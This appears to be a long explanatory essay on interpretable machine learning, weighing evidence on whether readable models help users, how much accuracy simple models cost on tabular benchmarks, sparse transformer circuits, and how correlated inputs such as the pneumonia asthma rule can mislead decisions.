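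This result fits the idea that the weights draw attention away from the apartment. But a visible formula may also have made the high price look justified, and a warning would weaken that effect too. The researchers recorded people's estimates but not their reasoning, so the result doesn't settle which explanation is right. The experiment still supports warning users about unusual cases. The researchers also propose asking users for their own estimate first and hiding the model's workings until users ask to see them.

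The same readable formula did help the researchers find the model's mistakes. They saw from the weights that $350,000 was too much for an extra bathroom, and designed the invented apartment around that error. They had time to examine the model itself and think about where it would fail, while the participants were working through a list of apartments. A developer can therefore have good reason to want a readable model even if its users catch no more errors with it.

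These results come from short sessions in which members of the public used a linear model to price homes. Participants could also see six measurements that the two-input model ignored, which may have made them doubt it. Doctors or loan officers might behave differently, but experts can also trust tools too much and misuse them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists did this with two interpretability tools, including software for generalized additive models.

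### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

A model made of rules can become more complex without using any more inputs. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways this can happen. Participants read sets of if-then rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

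The researchers varied the length of the rule sets, how often the same condition appeared, and the number of new concepts. A new concept is a combination of conditions that the reader has to treat as a unit. For example, a medical rule set might define "chest trouble" as "coughing and feverish, or breathless" and use that name in several rules.

New concepts slowed people down most. Each one added about 6 seconds to the time people took to reach a correct answer, while each extra line added about 1 second. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, compared with about 9 for going from two lines to ten. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two settings (food and medicine), and repeating conditions had no significant effect in either.

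People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination in full each time than when the rules used a name for it. A developer who shortens a rule set by defining terms may therefore make it slower to use, and counting lines or leaves would not reveal this.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had asked participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. Of the 900 people who started, they analysed only the 367 who passed a set of practice questions and took no more than five minutes on any answer. The results therefore describe people who could already read such rules.

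People were also slower and less accurate when they had to say whether changing one fact would change the outcome than when they only had to work out the outcome. This is a practical problem because someone refused a loan will often want to know what would have changed the decision.

Smaller models do not always seem clearer. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), a review, describes a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which users found larger models more comprehensible for one dataset and smaller models more comprehensible for another. The review points out that most studies favouring small models test whether people can follow the rules, while this study also took account of what users already knew. A very short rule may be easy to follow but leave out facts that the reader thinks are important.

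### Readable and unreadable inputs

Whether people understand a model's inputs also depends on what they already know. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022), which draws on experience of introducing models in five fields, gives the example of an input named "M_miss_DOB". Most readers wouldn't understand that name, but "Mother is missing date of birth" is clear. Units matter too. An income of $50,000 is easier to think about than the same income rescaled to 0.67, an example from MIT CSAIL's lecture for developers, *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML*.

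In child welfare, one of the five fields, social workers had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The score came from a lasso model with more than 400 inputs. Zytek and colleagues showed the social workers how much each input contributed to a score. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the inputs, not from the model or the type of explanation. For example, one input read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". The social workers preferred plain wording, such as "the child has no siblings".

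Clear wording did not always make an input understandable. The model gave a much lower risk estimate when both parents' dates of birth were missing, and one expert could not imagine why this would protect a child. Such an input may still predict well, but a user who cannot see why it matters has little basis for deciding when to trust it.

Reducing the number of inputs can make a model harder to understand. Principal component analysis replaces many measurements with a few weighted sums that preserve most of the variation in the data. MIT CSAIL shows a decision tree that predicts house prices from such sums. A reader can follow the tree's branches but can't tell what the question at each branch means, so the tree fails Lipton's test of decomposability. It also saves less work than it appears to, because calculating even one sum requires all the original measurements.

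Other combinations do help, such as adding up a child's referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse to get a total that a social worker can understand at once. But the total hides which kind of abuse somebody reported, and a broader score such as "neighborhood quality" can hide much more. Six clinicians who worked with Zytek and colleagues on predicting complications after heart surgery found some averages harder to interpret than the original signals, such as a patient's pulse over time.

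Developers can sometimes suit both the model and the reader by displaying inputs in a different form from the one the model uses. A program can calculate with the rescaled income and display it in dollars, or turn a set of yes-or-no inputs back into a single category. It can also mark values it filled in for missing data. Satellite operators asked for this after mistaking filled-in values for real measurements.

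The evidence on readable inputs is less rigorous than the apartment experiments because it comes mainly from working with users, not from randomly giving some people readable inputs and others unreadable ones. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable inputs and found only one that directly measured interpretability in a user study. Still, it hardly takes an experiment to show that people can't judge whether a weight on "M_miss_DOB" is sensible without knowing what the name stands for.

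### The New York manhole project

Engineers who know what the inputs mean may be able to spot errors in the data as well as in the model. Rudin began working on New York City's power grid in 2007, to predict manhole fires and explosions so that the power company could decide which manholes to repair first. The messy data included dispatchers' typed notes about reported problems and records of underground equipment dating back to the 1880s.

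Rudin recalls that complex methods predicted no better than logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. But the team could discuss the simpler model with the power engineers, whose comments helped the team find problems in the data and define the task better. Rudin credits this with making the predictions more accurate overall. Beyond manholes, Rudin, Waltz and colleagues describe versions of the same process for ranking cables, joints and transformers by their risk of failure.

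The case shows a benefit that the apartment experiments could not have detected, because their participants could adjust one price at a time but could not correct the data or retrain the model. The engineers had expert knowledge and could influence both the data and the model.

The manhole project is weaker evidence about what caused the improvement. In the apartment experiments, random assignment made the groups similar on average in everything except what they saw of the model. The manhole project had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the same faults the engineers would have found with a black box and a good post-hoc explanation. The team also built a tool for inspecting the records of individual manholes, which helped it remove outliers and misleading inputs. That tool, or regular conversations with engineers, may explain some of the improvement.

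A single success may also be unrepresentative, since people are more likely to retell a project that went well. The claims can also grow stronger in the retelling. In an account of a 2026 talk by Rudin, highly accurate black boxes failed in practice and interpretable models then improved accuracy. The earlier written version reports only that the complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and neither version gives figures for the improvement. A stronger test would be to plant known faults in a dataset, randomly assign similar teams of engineers a readable model or a black box, and count the faults each team finds.

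## How much accuracy do fewer inputs and simpler models cost?

The engineers on the manhole project lost no accuracy by using a readable model, because complex methods predicted no better. Other developers may have to accept more errors. The accuracy lost by choosing a simple model is the difference in error between the best simple model and the best model of any kind, measured on the same unseen data. This difference can grow when somebody invents a better black box, even if the simple models stay the same.

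### Early cases where complexity added little

In *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993), Robert Holte tested rules that use only one input. For each value of an input, such as each kind of smell a mushroom can have, Holte's program predicts the most common outcome among training examples with that value. It builds one such rule for every input and keeps the rule with the fewest mistakes. A rule based on smell alone was 98.4% accurate at separating poisonous mushrooms from edible ones.

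The one-input rules were on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4, a leading decision-tree method, across 16 datasets that researchers often used at the time. The gap was under three points on nine of the datasets. But on a dataset of chess endgames, where the task was to predict whether White could win, the one-input rule was right 67.6% of the time, while C4 was right 99.2% of the time.

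Tapio Elomaa's reply, *In Defense of C4.5* (1994), questioned whether the datasets were representative and argued that even the small differences were significant. In Holte's own results, for example, C4 raised accuracy on a thyroid disease dataset from 95.0% to 97.7%, which removed more than half of the mistakes.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) later studied COMPAS, the secret score that US courts use, in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They used ProPublica's records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict who would be arrested again within two years.

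| Model | Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | up to 137 | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression | 2 (age and number of previous convictions) | 66.8% |
| Support vector machine (a nonlinear black box) | 7 | 65.2% |

About 45% of the defendants in these records were arrested again, so a model that always predicted "no new arrest" would have been right about 55% of the time. None of the four models was much more accurate than that, and the one with two inputs was as accurate as any of the others.

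The comparison with COMPAS has weaknesses. The company that owns COMPAS replied that the risk score uses only six of the 137 inputs, and that most of the others help officials identify a defendant's needs. Dressel and Farid also trained their regressions on people from Broward County, which may have given the regressions an advantage over a score designed for national use. Local training doesn't explain why the support vector machine, trained on the same people with more inputs, did no better than the two-input model.

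All four accuracies also come from a distorted sample. Matias Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that ProPublica had kept some people with less than two years of records who were arrested again, while leaving out similar people who were not. This raised the apparent rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%.

The Fragile Families Challenge was a tougher test of simple models, because many teams competed to beat one. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. The organisers had data on about 4,200 families from a long-running US study, with nearly 13,000 variables recorded between a child's birth and age nine. For half of the families, they gave 160 teams six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The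 teams had to predict the same outcomes for the other families.

The simple model was a regression with four inputs. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, education and marital status. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The organisers scored all predictions with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the training average)

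so a perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the average scores 0. The best entries scored only about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Many used complex methods and thousands of variables, yet they were only slightly better than the four-input regression. The teams' predictions also tended to go wrong for the same families, whatever method they used.

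One objection is that about 2,100 training families are too few to learn from 13,000 variables, so a complex model might do better with more data. Lundberg and others later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why their outcomes were hard to predict. They concluded in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024) that researchers should expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

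### Comparisons across many datasets

Single cases can be unusual, and people may remember them because the result was surprising. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a broader comparison by David Hand, in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones.

That figure can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a model that always predicts the most common outcome is wrong 40% of the time, a simple model 13% and a complex model 10%. The simple model achieves 27 points of the complex model's 30-point improvement, or 90%, but makes 30% more mistakes.

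In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model, for a total of 68,500 training runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This means only that an additive model can sometimes match a black box. Some of the researchers had helped develop one of the additive models in the comparison.

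Billa and colleagues covered far more datasets (216) but compared interpretable methods only with each other, so their results can't show how much accuracy a developer loses by giving up black boxes. The choice of interpretable model did matter. On the 137 datasets where the target was a number, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) ranked first and linear models came near the bottom.

Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, came second, and its scores were not significantly different from those of EBMs. It did relatively worse on larger datasets, apparently because favoring short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns.

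On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no target, EBMs performed slightly better than the other methods, most of which had overlapping results. Billa and colleagues found no property of a dataset that reliably predicted which method would perform best, so a developer has to try several.

Their results also suggest that models can often use fewer inputs with little loss of accuracy. The lasso predicted numerical targets about as well as ordinary linear regression while using fewer inputs. But both are linear models, and ordinary regression already had trouble with curved relationships, so a more flexible model might lose accuracy if it dropped the same inputs.

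### The wrong simple model can be very expensive

A direct comparison with a black box comes from Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*. The black box here is XGBoost, which trains many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The scores are macro F1. For each class, F1 combines precision (the share of predictions of that class that are right) with recall (the share of the class that the model finds):

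F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average over all classes, and the best possible score is 1.

| What the model predicts | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Gap between XGBoost and the better simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.015 |
| Whether a customer leaves a bank | 0.750 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.015 |
| Whether income is over $50,000 | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.028 |
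| Whether an email is spam | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.036 |
| How acceptable a car is | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.042 |
| Type of forest cover | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.098 |
| Phase of a hand gesture | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.190 |

Logistic regression is only 0.015 behind XGBoost for credit risk, but it is 0.466 behind for forest cover, nearly half the scale, and 0.616 behind for cars. A decision tree is only 0.042 behind for cars, so a developer who had tried only logistic regression might wrongly conclude that the problem needs a black box. The dataset's creators rated the cars using a hierarchy of rules, which a tree can represent far more easily than a weighted sum can.

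The gap between two models can look larger in macro F1 than in the number of mistakes they make, so a gap of 0.466 doesn't mean 46.6 more mistakes per hundred cases. Macro F1 gives every class equal weight, so a model that fails on a few rare types of forest scores badly even if it classifies most of the land correctly.

Elhadri and colleagues class every decision tree as interpretable, regardless of its size. The forest dataset has 581,012 cases, and a tree that predicts them well could have thousands of leaves. The gaps for trees in the table may therefore understate how much accuracy is lost by using a tree small enough for a person to read from top to bottom. Billa and colleagues limited their ordinary trees to a depth of six for this reason.

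### How additive models compare with the latest black boxes

For about two decades, the strongest methods for tabular data were collections of trees such as XGBoost and LightGBM. Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) describe in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* how tabular foundation models have overtaken them. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that has learned from an enormous number of other tables how inputs tend to relate to targets. Given a new table, it reads the rows with known outcomes and predicts the rest without further training. The largest version of Kumo Tabular has about 214 million weights and learned entirely from artificial tables.

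TabArena, a public benchmark, compares such models with older methods on 51 real datasets of 748 to 150,000 rows. It ranks them by Elo, a rating system from chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on another foundation model, explains that a lead of 400 points means that a method should win ten comparisons for each one it loses. For a lead of d points, the expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

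Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so a model that always loses by a hair gets a low rating. TabArena therefore also reports how far each method is from the best result on each dataset:

(method's error − best error) / method's error

A method's improvability is the average of this figure over all datasets. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the standings of 99 methods from November 2026, and the table below shows five of them. Every entry except the foundation model is an ensemble, meaning a combination of several tuned models.

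| Method | Elo | Improvability, all 51 datasets | 38 datasets with classes to predict | 13 datasets with numbers to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular (largest version) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 17.1% | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

By the Elo formula, LightGBM should beat an EBM in about 71% of comparisons, and Kumo Tabular should beat the EBM in about 98%. The differences in error are smaller. If all the averages came from a single dataset, the EBM's error would be about 4% higher than LightGBM's, since (1 − 0.171) / (1 − 0.206) = 1.04, and about 20% higher than Kumo Tabular's. These percentages are approximate because an average of ratios doesn't convert exactly into a ratio of averages.

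For yes-or-no targets, TabArena bases its error on how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. For numeric targets, it uses the typical size of the prediction error. A 20% higher error therefore doesn't necessarily mean 20% more wrong decisions.

In 2001, Breiman preferred random forests to readable trees because the forests predicted better. EBMs, which people can read curve by curve, now rank above random forests overall on TabArena, although random forests are still slightly ahead on the 13 datasets with numerical targets. A developer in 2001 with today's additive models might have lost no accuracy by using them. They are less accurate than the best black boxes on TabArena because black boxes have improved as well.

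The EBM in the table is also less readable than a single EBM, because it combines several. The best single configuration has a rating of 1,220, and an EBM with default settings has 1,192. Both may have many curves, because TabArena doesn't limit the number, so we can't infer much from its results about how much accuracy a model with only five or ten curves would lose.

Kumo Tabular's advantage is smaller on some kinds of data. BeyondArena, a larger benchmark, includes 18 datasets where the test cases come from groups that are absent from the training data, such as new patients when each patient has several records. Kumo Tabular ranks fourth on these, behind LightGBM and two task-specific neural networks, and ninth on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. The TabArena gap may therefore not apply to such data, but the published BeyondArena standings don't include EBMs, so we can't tell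 from them how an additive model would compare.

### Making foundation models more readable

Researchers have tried to keep the accuracy of foundation models while making their predictions easier to inspect. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, use a foundation model to construct a linear model for each case. Their method, TICL³, works as follows:

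1. It fits one linear model for the whole dataset to the foundation model's predictions.
2. For a new case, it uses the foundation model to find the most similar training cases.
3. It fits a second linear model to the errors that the first one makes on those similar cases.
4. It adds the two models' weights together and uses the result to make the prediction.

For example, the first model might give income a weight of 0.30, and the second might correct this by −0.10 for one applicant, so income has a weight of 0.20 in that applicant's prediction. The linear model makes the prediction itself, so its weights are not a post-hoc guess about what another model did.

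Over 386 evaluations on classification datasets, TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2, the foundation model it uses. It beat CatBoost, another strong tree method, in 266 of them. The gap to TabICLv2 is small, but TICL³ doesn't produce a single model that a person could read in advance. Income can have different weights for two applicants, and the weights don't show why the foundation model treated certain past applicants as similar. A regulator could check the arithmetic of one decision and still be unable to find out how the system treats income in general.

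*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) presents a method that makes each prediction a weighted average of past outcomes. For example, the method might compare a loan applicant with four past borrowers and give them weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If all but the third repaid, the predicted chance of repayment is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8, or 80%. A loan officer can look up those four borrowers and judge whether they are comparable to the applicant.

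This method, KernelICL, performed about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. Its predictions are easier to read when fewer past cases have a substantial weight. Miftachov and colleagues measure this with perplexity, which equals 20 if 20 cases share the weight equally. A developer can adjust the method to concentrate the weight on fewer cases. But a neural network still determines which cases count as similar, and the loan officer may not be able to see why.

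Elhadri and colleagues take a third approach with XNNTab, an ordinary neural network that also learns a set of more specific features. A separate program tries to describe each feature with a short rule, such as "under 20.5 years old and working at most 24.5 hours a week". A linear model then makes the prediction from these features. XNNTab scores 0.700 for credit risk and 0.878 for forest cover, compared with 0.716 and 0.942 for XGBoost.

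The rules are short, with just over two conditions on average, but a prediction can involve many of them. On average, about three features are active at a time for spam and 115 for forest cover, so a person would have to read 115 rules to follow a typical forest cover prediction. The rules also describe their features only partially. The rule about young part-time workers covers 43% of the people who strongly activate its feature, and for some features the program finds no rule.

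A foundation model can also produce a model that is readable in the ordinary sense. Miftachov and colleagues mention GAMformer, which takes a table as input and outputs the curves of an additive model. People can inspect the curves without knowing how GAMformer produced them, just as they can use a score without knowing how FasterRisk found the points. This approach avoids the main weakness of TICL³ and KernelICL, but the final model can represent only what an additive model can.

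### Does the cost depend on noise?

If Rudin is right about noise, fewer inputs and simpler models should lose little accuracy where outcomes are noisy and may lose a lot where they are not. Holte's chess endgames fit this, because the position fully determines whether White can win, and the one-input rule was more than 30 points behind in accuracy. Fragile Families fits too, because nobody could predict the outcomes well and complex methods added little.

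The results of Elhadri and colleagues mostly follow the same pattern. If XGBoost's score roughly indicates how predictable an outcome is, the noisiest problems apart from gestures are credit risk, customers leaving and income. These three also have the smallest gaps between XGBoost and the better simple model, 0.015 to 0.028. The gaps are 0.036 to 0.098 for spam, cars and forest cover, where XGBoost scores above 0.94.

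The gestures dataset is the exception. XGBoost scores only 0.638 on it, yet the better simple model scores 0.190 lower. Either the problem is noisy and a more complex model still helps, or it only looks noisy because XGBoost has missed part of the pattern. The score alone isn't enough to tell which, because the lowest error anyone has achieved is only an upper limit on the noise. Seven datasets are also too few to establish a general rule.

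Billa and colleagues examined whether noise affected results across their 137 numerical datasets. They estimated noise by predicting each case from its most similar neighbour and measuring the error. Where this error was higher, all the interpretable methods performed worse, by roughly the same amount except for methods based on neighbours, which worsened more. This pattern would be expected if noise limits every model. But the comparison didn't include a black box, and the error also rises when a dataset has too few cases to contain close neighbours.

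The success of foundation models is harder to reconcile with Rudin's stronger statements. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems, because they can't. On TabArena, Kumo Tabular should now beat a tuned LightGBM ensemble in about 96% of comparisons. No later model could have beaten LightGBM so consistently if LightGBM had reached the limit set by noise on most of those datasets, so some of what looked like noise must have been a pattern that the older methods missed.

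These wins may still be small where outcomes are noisy, because improvability gives low-noise datasets more influence. If a black box has an error of 30% on a noisy problem and a simple model has 32%, the simple model's improvability is 2/32, or about 6%. If their errors on a problem with almost no noise are 0.5% and 5% respectively, it is 90%. The average is 48%, although the simple model does almost as well on the noisy problem. The EBM's 20.6% could also come from small gaps on most datasets and large ones on a few.

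TabArena's averages therefore can't show whether Rudin is right about noisy problems. Researchers could test the claim by sorting the 51 datasets by the lowest error any method has achieved and checking whether the gap for a small, readable model shrinks as that error rises. They would need to include sparse models, because Rudin's claim is about models that fit on an index card, not EBMs with a curve for every input.

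### What a percentage point means in practice

A gap of one percentage point in accuracy is 100 more errors in 10,000 cases. In cancer screening, those errors could mean healthy people coming back for another scan or cancers going undetected. A developer should therefore count each kind of error separately before deciding that a gap is small.

The choice of model can change the predictions for many more people than the difference in error counts. Suppose a bank tests a readable model and a black box on 10,000 past applicants. Only the black box is right about 400 of them, and only the readable model is right about another 300. The readable model makes 100 more errors, but the two models' predictions differ for 700 people.

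The bank can be fairly confident that this difference is real. The standard error of the difference is about √700, or 26 errors, so a gap of 100 is nearly four standard errors. With only 1,000 applicants and the same proportions, the black box would lead by 40 to 30. The gap would still be one percentage point, but the standard error would be about 8 errors, so a gap of 10 could easily be due to chance. The credit-risk dataset in Elhadri and colleagues' table has only 1,000 cases, so the gap of 0.015 between logistic regression and XGBoost is weak evidence that either is better.

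An accuracy gap also matters only relative to the performance goal. Suppose the readable model has an error of 27% and the black box has an error of 26%. If the bank needs an error of at most 28%, both models meet the goal and Google's advice is to choose the readable one, but if the goal is 26.5%, only the black box meets it.

Test accuracy doesn't measure all the benefits of a readable model. Suppose the readable model helps the bank's staff notice that a branch has been recording monthly incomes as annual ones. If correcting the records prevents 150 errors per 10,000 applicants, the readable model will then make fewer errors than a black box that started with 100 fewer, as long as nobody would have found the fault otherwise. The manhole project suggests that this can happen, but there are no good estimates of how often it does.

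### Images and language

For tabular data, a developer can usually measure how much accuracy a simple model loses by training it alongside a complex one and comparing the results. For general image recognition and language tasks, nobody knows of a small model that performs adequately, so a model that a person could work through by hand would lose nearly all of the ability. Researchers have instead tried to make large neural networks easier to understand by removing most of their connections.

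The best-known attempt is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. A transformer is the type of neural network behind modern language models, and each of its weights sets how strongly one number in the network affects another. A standard (dense) transformer uses almost all of its weights, which makes it very hard to trace how the network reaches an answer.

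Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The models still read ordinary code and could have many neurons, but each neuron had only a few connections. Because this method restricts weights rather than inputs, it is closer to Google's advice on simplicity than to its advice on using few inputs.

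The researchers then looked for the circuit behind each of several simple abilities, meaning the smallest part of the network that can perform the task. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one sparse model, the circuit works like this:

1. Two neurons in an early layer respond to quotation marks. One detects that there is a mark, and the other distinguishes single marks from double ones.
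2. A later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.
3. The model predicts a closing mark of that type.

Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models that were about equally good at predicting text. The circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller on average. Deleting only the few parts in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task. This is good evidence that the model uses the circuit, and a heat map or an imitation of the model can't provide such evidence.

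For a model of a given size, sparser weights made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3, from 2020, has thousands of times as many weights. The researchers also estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of similar ability, partly because current chips are designed for dense calculations.

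They also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' internal numbers, so that a mixture of layers from both could still predict text. This would let a developer keep the dense model and its abilities. But the sparse model is a post-hoc explanation, so the developer has to check that the dense model works in the same way.

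A successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something different in another. The researchers tested OpenAI's sparse coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. They could individually interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, far more than in the dense ones. In Lipton's terms, this makes a sparse transformer more decomposable. It is still far from simulatable, because even a person who understood each of its several million weights could not work through them all to predict the next word.

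## When does a correlated input lead to a wrong decision?

A model can meet its performance goal on unseen data and still lead to bad decisions. Test accuracy measures how well a model predicts past outcomes, under the decisions people were making at the time. If people use the model to make different decisions, the outcomes may change.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares deciding whether to carry an umbrella when it's cloudy with deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought. The umbrella won't affect the rain, so the first decision only requires knowing how likely rain is. The dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain.

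Suppose villagers dance when they see clouds, so rain follows 60% of dances but falls on only 10% of other days. Seeing a dance is therefore a good reason to take an umbrella. But a farmer who wants rain has no reason to pay for an extra dance, because the clouds lead to both the dancing and the rain.

Kleinberg and colleagues express the difference with a derivative. If X₀ is the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, the gain from doing slightly more of the action is

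dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct benefit of the action, which depends on what Y turns out to be and so requires predicting Y. The second is the benefit of changing Y, which requires knowing the action's causal effect on Y. The second term is zero for the umbrella, and the first term is zero for the dance. Many decisions involve both terms.

The same applies to Google's example of basketball shoes and height. A clothes shop could reasonably show longer trousers to customers who have bought basketball shoes, since its choice of trousers won't change anyone's height. Google warns only against using a model trained to detect correlations to make causal inferences, or implying that it can.

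Kleinberg and colleagues' main example of an umbrella decision is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year gets the pain and little of the benefit. The researchers trained a lasso with 3,305 inputs on US Medicare claims to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. About 4% of all patients died in the period they studied, but 44% of the 1% with the highest predicted risk did, according to the paper's table (the text gives 56%).

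The predictions can be useful even if none of the 3,305 weights is causal. The researchers estimated that giving the riskiest 10% of operations to other eligible patients would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year. It would also delay surgery for about 38,500 people who would have lived, and we can't decide whether that trade-off is acceptable from predictions of death alone.

Bail resembles the umbrella decision in that a judge has to predict whether a defendant will commit a crime if released, but the records show what happened only to defendants whom judges released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that an algorithm could reduce both crime and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. They stress that such results depend on unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions. A hospital deciding which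 patients it can safely send home has the same problem.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a group of US researchers tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could treat at home, which would be cheaper and more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes their data, which covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. There were 46 inputs, such as age, temperature and other diseases. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest. When each model selected the same share of patients as likely survivors, the death rates among those patients were within one percentage point of each other.

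One of the eight methods, which produced if-then rules, learned from one of the project's pneumonia datasets that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). The pattern was real, because doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Neither account gives figures for how much each factor contributed.

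If a hospital had used this rule to decide whom to admit, it would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that made the rule true. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma and 11% of other patients die in hospital, but 25% of those with asthma would die at home. If the hospital sent home 1,000 patients with asthma because a model rated them "low risk", 250 would die instead of 50.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the danger. The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among patients classified as low-risk. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) presents a set of rules that met this standard. The rules classified 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died. But all 1,521 had been in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that they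 had assumed such patients would do no worse at home, and planned to check this with data that included outpatients.

Replacing correlations with causes would not have solved the problem either, because asthma does affect survival in these data. It leads to intensive care, which improves survival, but it also makes the illness more dangerous. The model combines these two effects, and the hospital's decision would remove the effect of intensive care. So whether asthma's weight is right depends on how someone uses the prediction. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model correct for an insurer, who wants to forecast deaths under the usual treatment, but not for a doctor choosing the treatment.

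### What the readable model exposed

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the 1990s project, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. Although they could have fixed the asthma problem, they worried that a network might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. For example, it might have associated pregnancy with lower risk because pregnant women also receive aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it.

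Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten interactions on the same 14,199 patients. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. The additive model scored 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here.

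The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, but this is weak evidence for readable models because the researchers already knew what to look for. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain are more interesting because they showed that both conditions lowered the predicted risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

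The graph for heart rate revealed a different fault. It showed no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no values in that range. The database had recorded both normal and missing heart rates as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

In each case, a reader had to know enough to find the graph odd. Readers would probably accept an equally misleading graph that matched what doctors expect.

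### Deleting the input or editing its curve

Deleting asthma from the inputs and retraining the model may not fix the problem at all in this dataset. Another of the 46 inputs counts how many of ten listed diseases the patient has, and asthma is one of the ten. The other nine also have their own inputs, so subtracting them from the count shows whether the patient has asthma.

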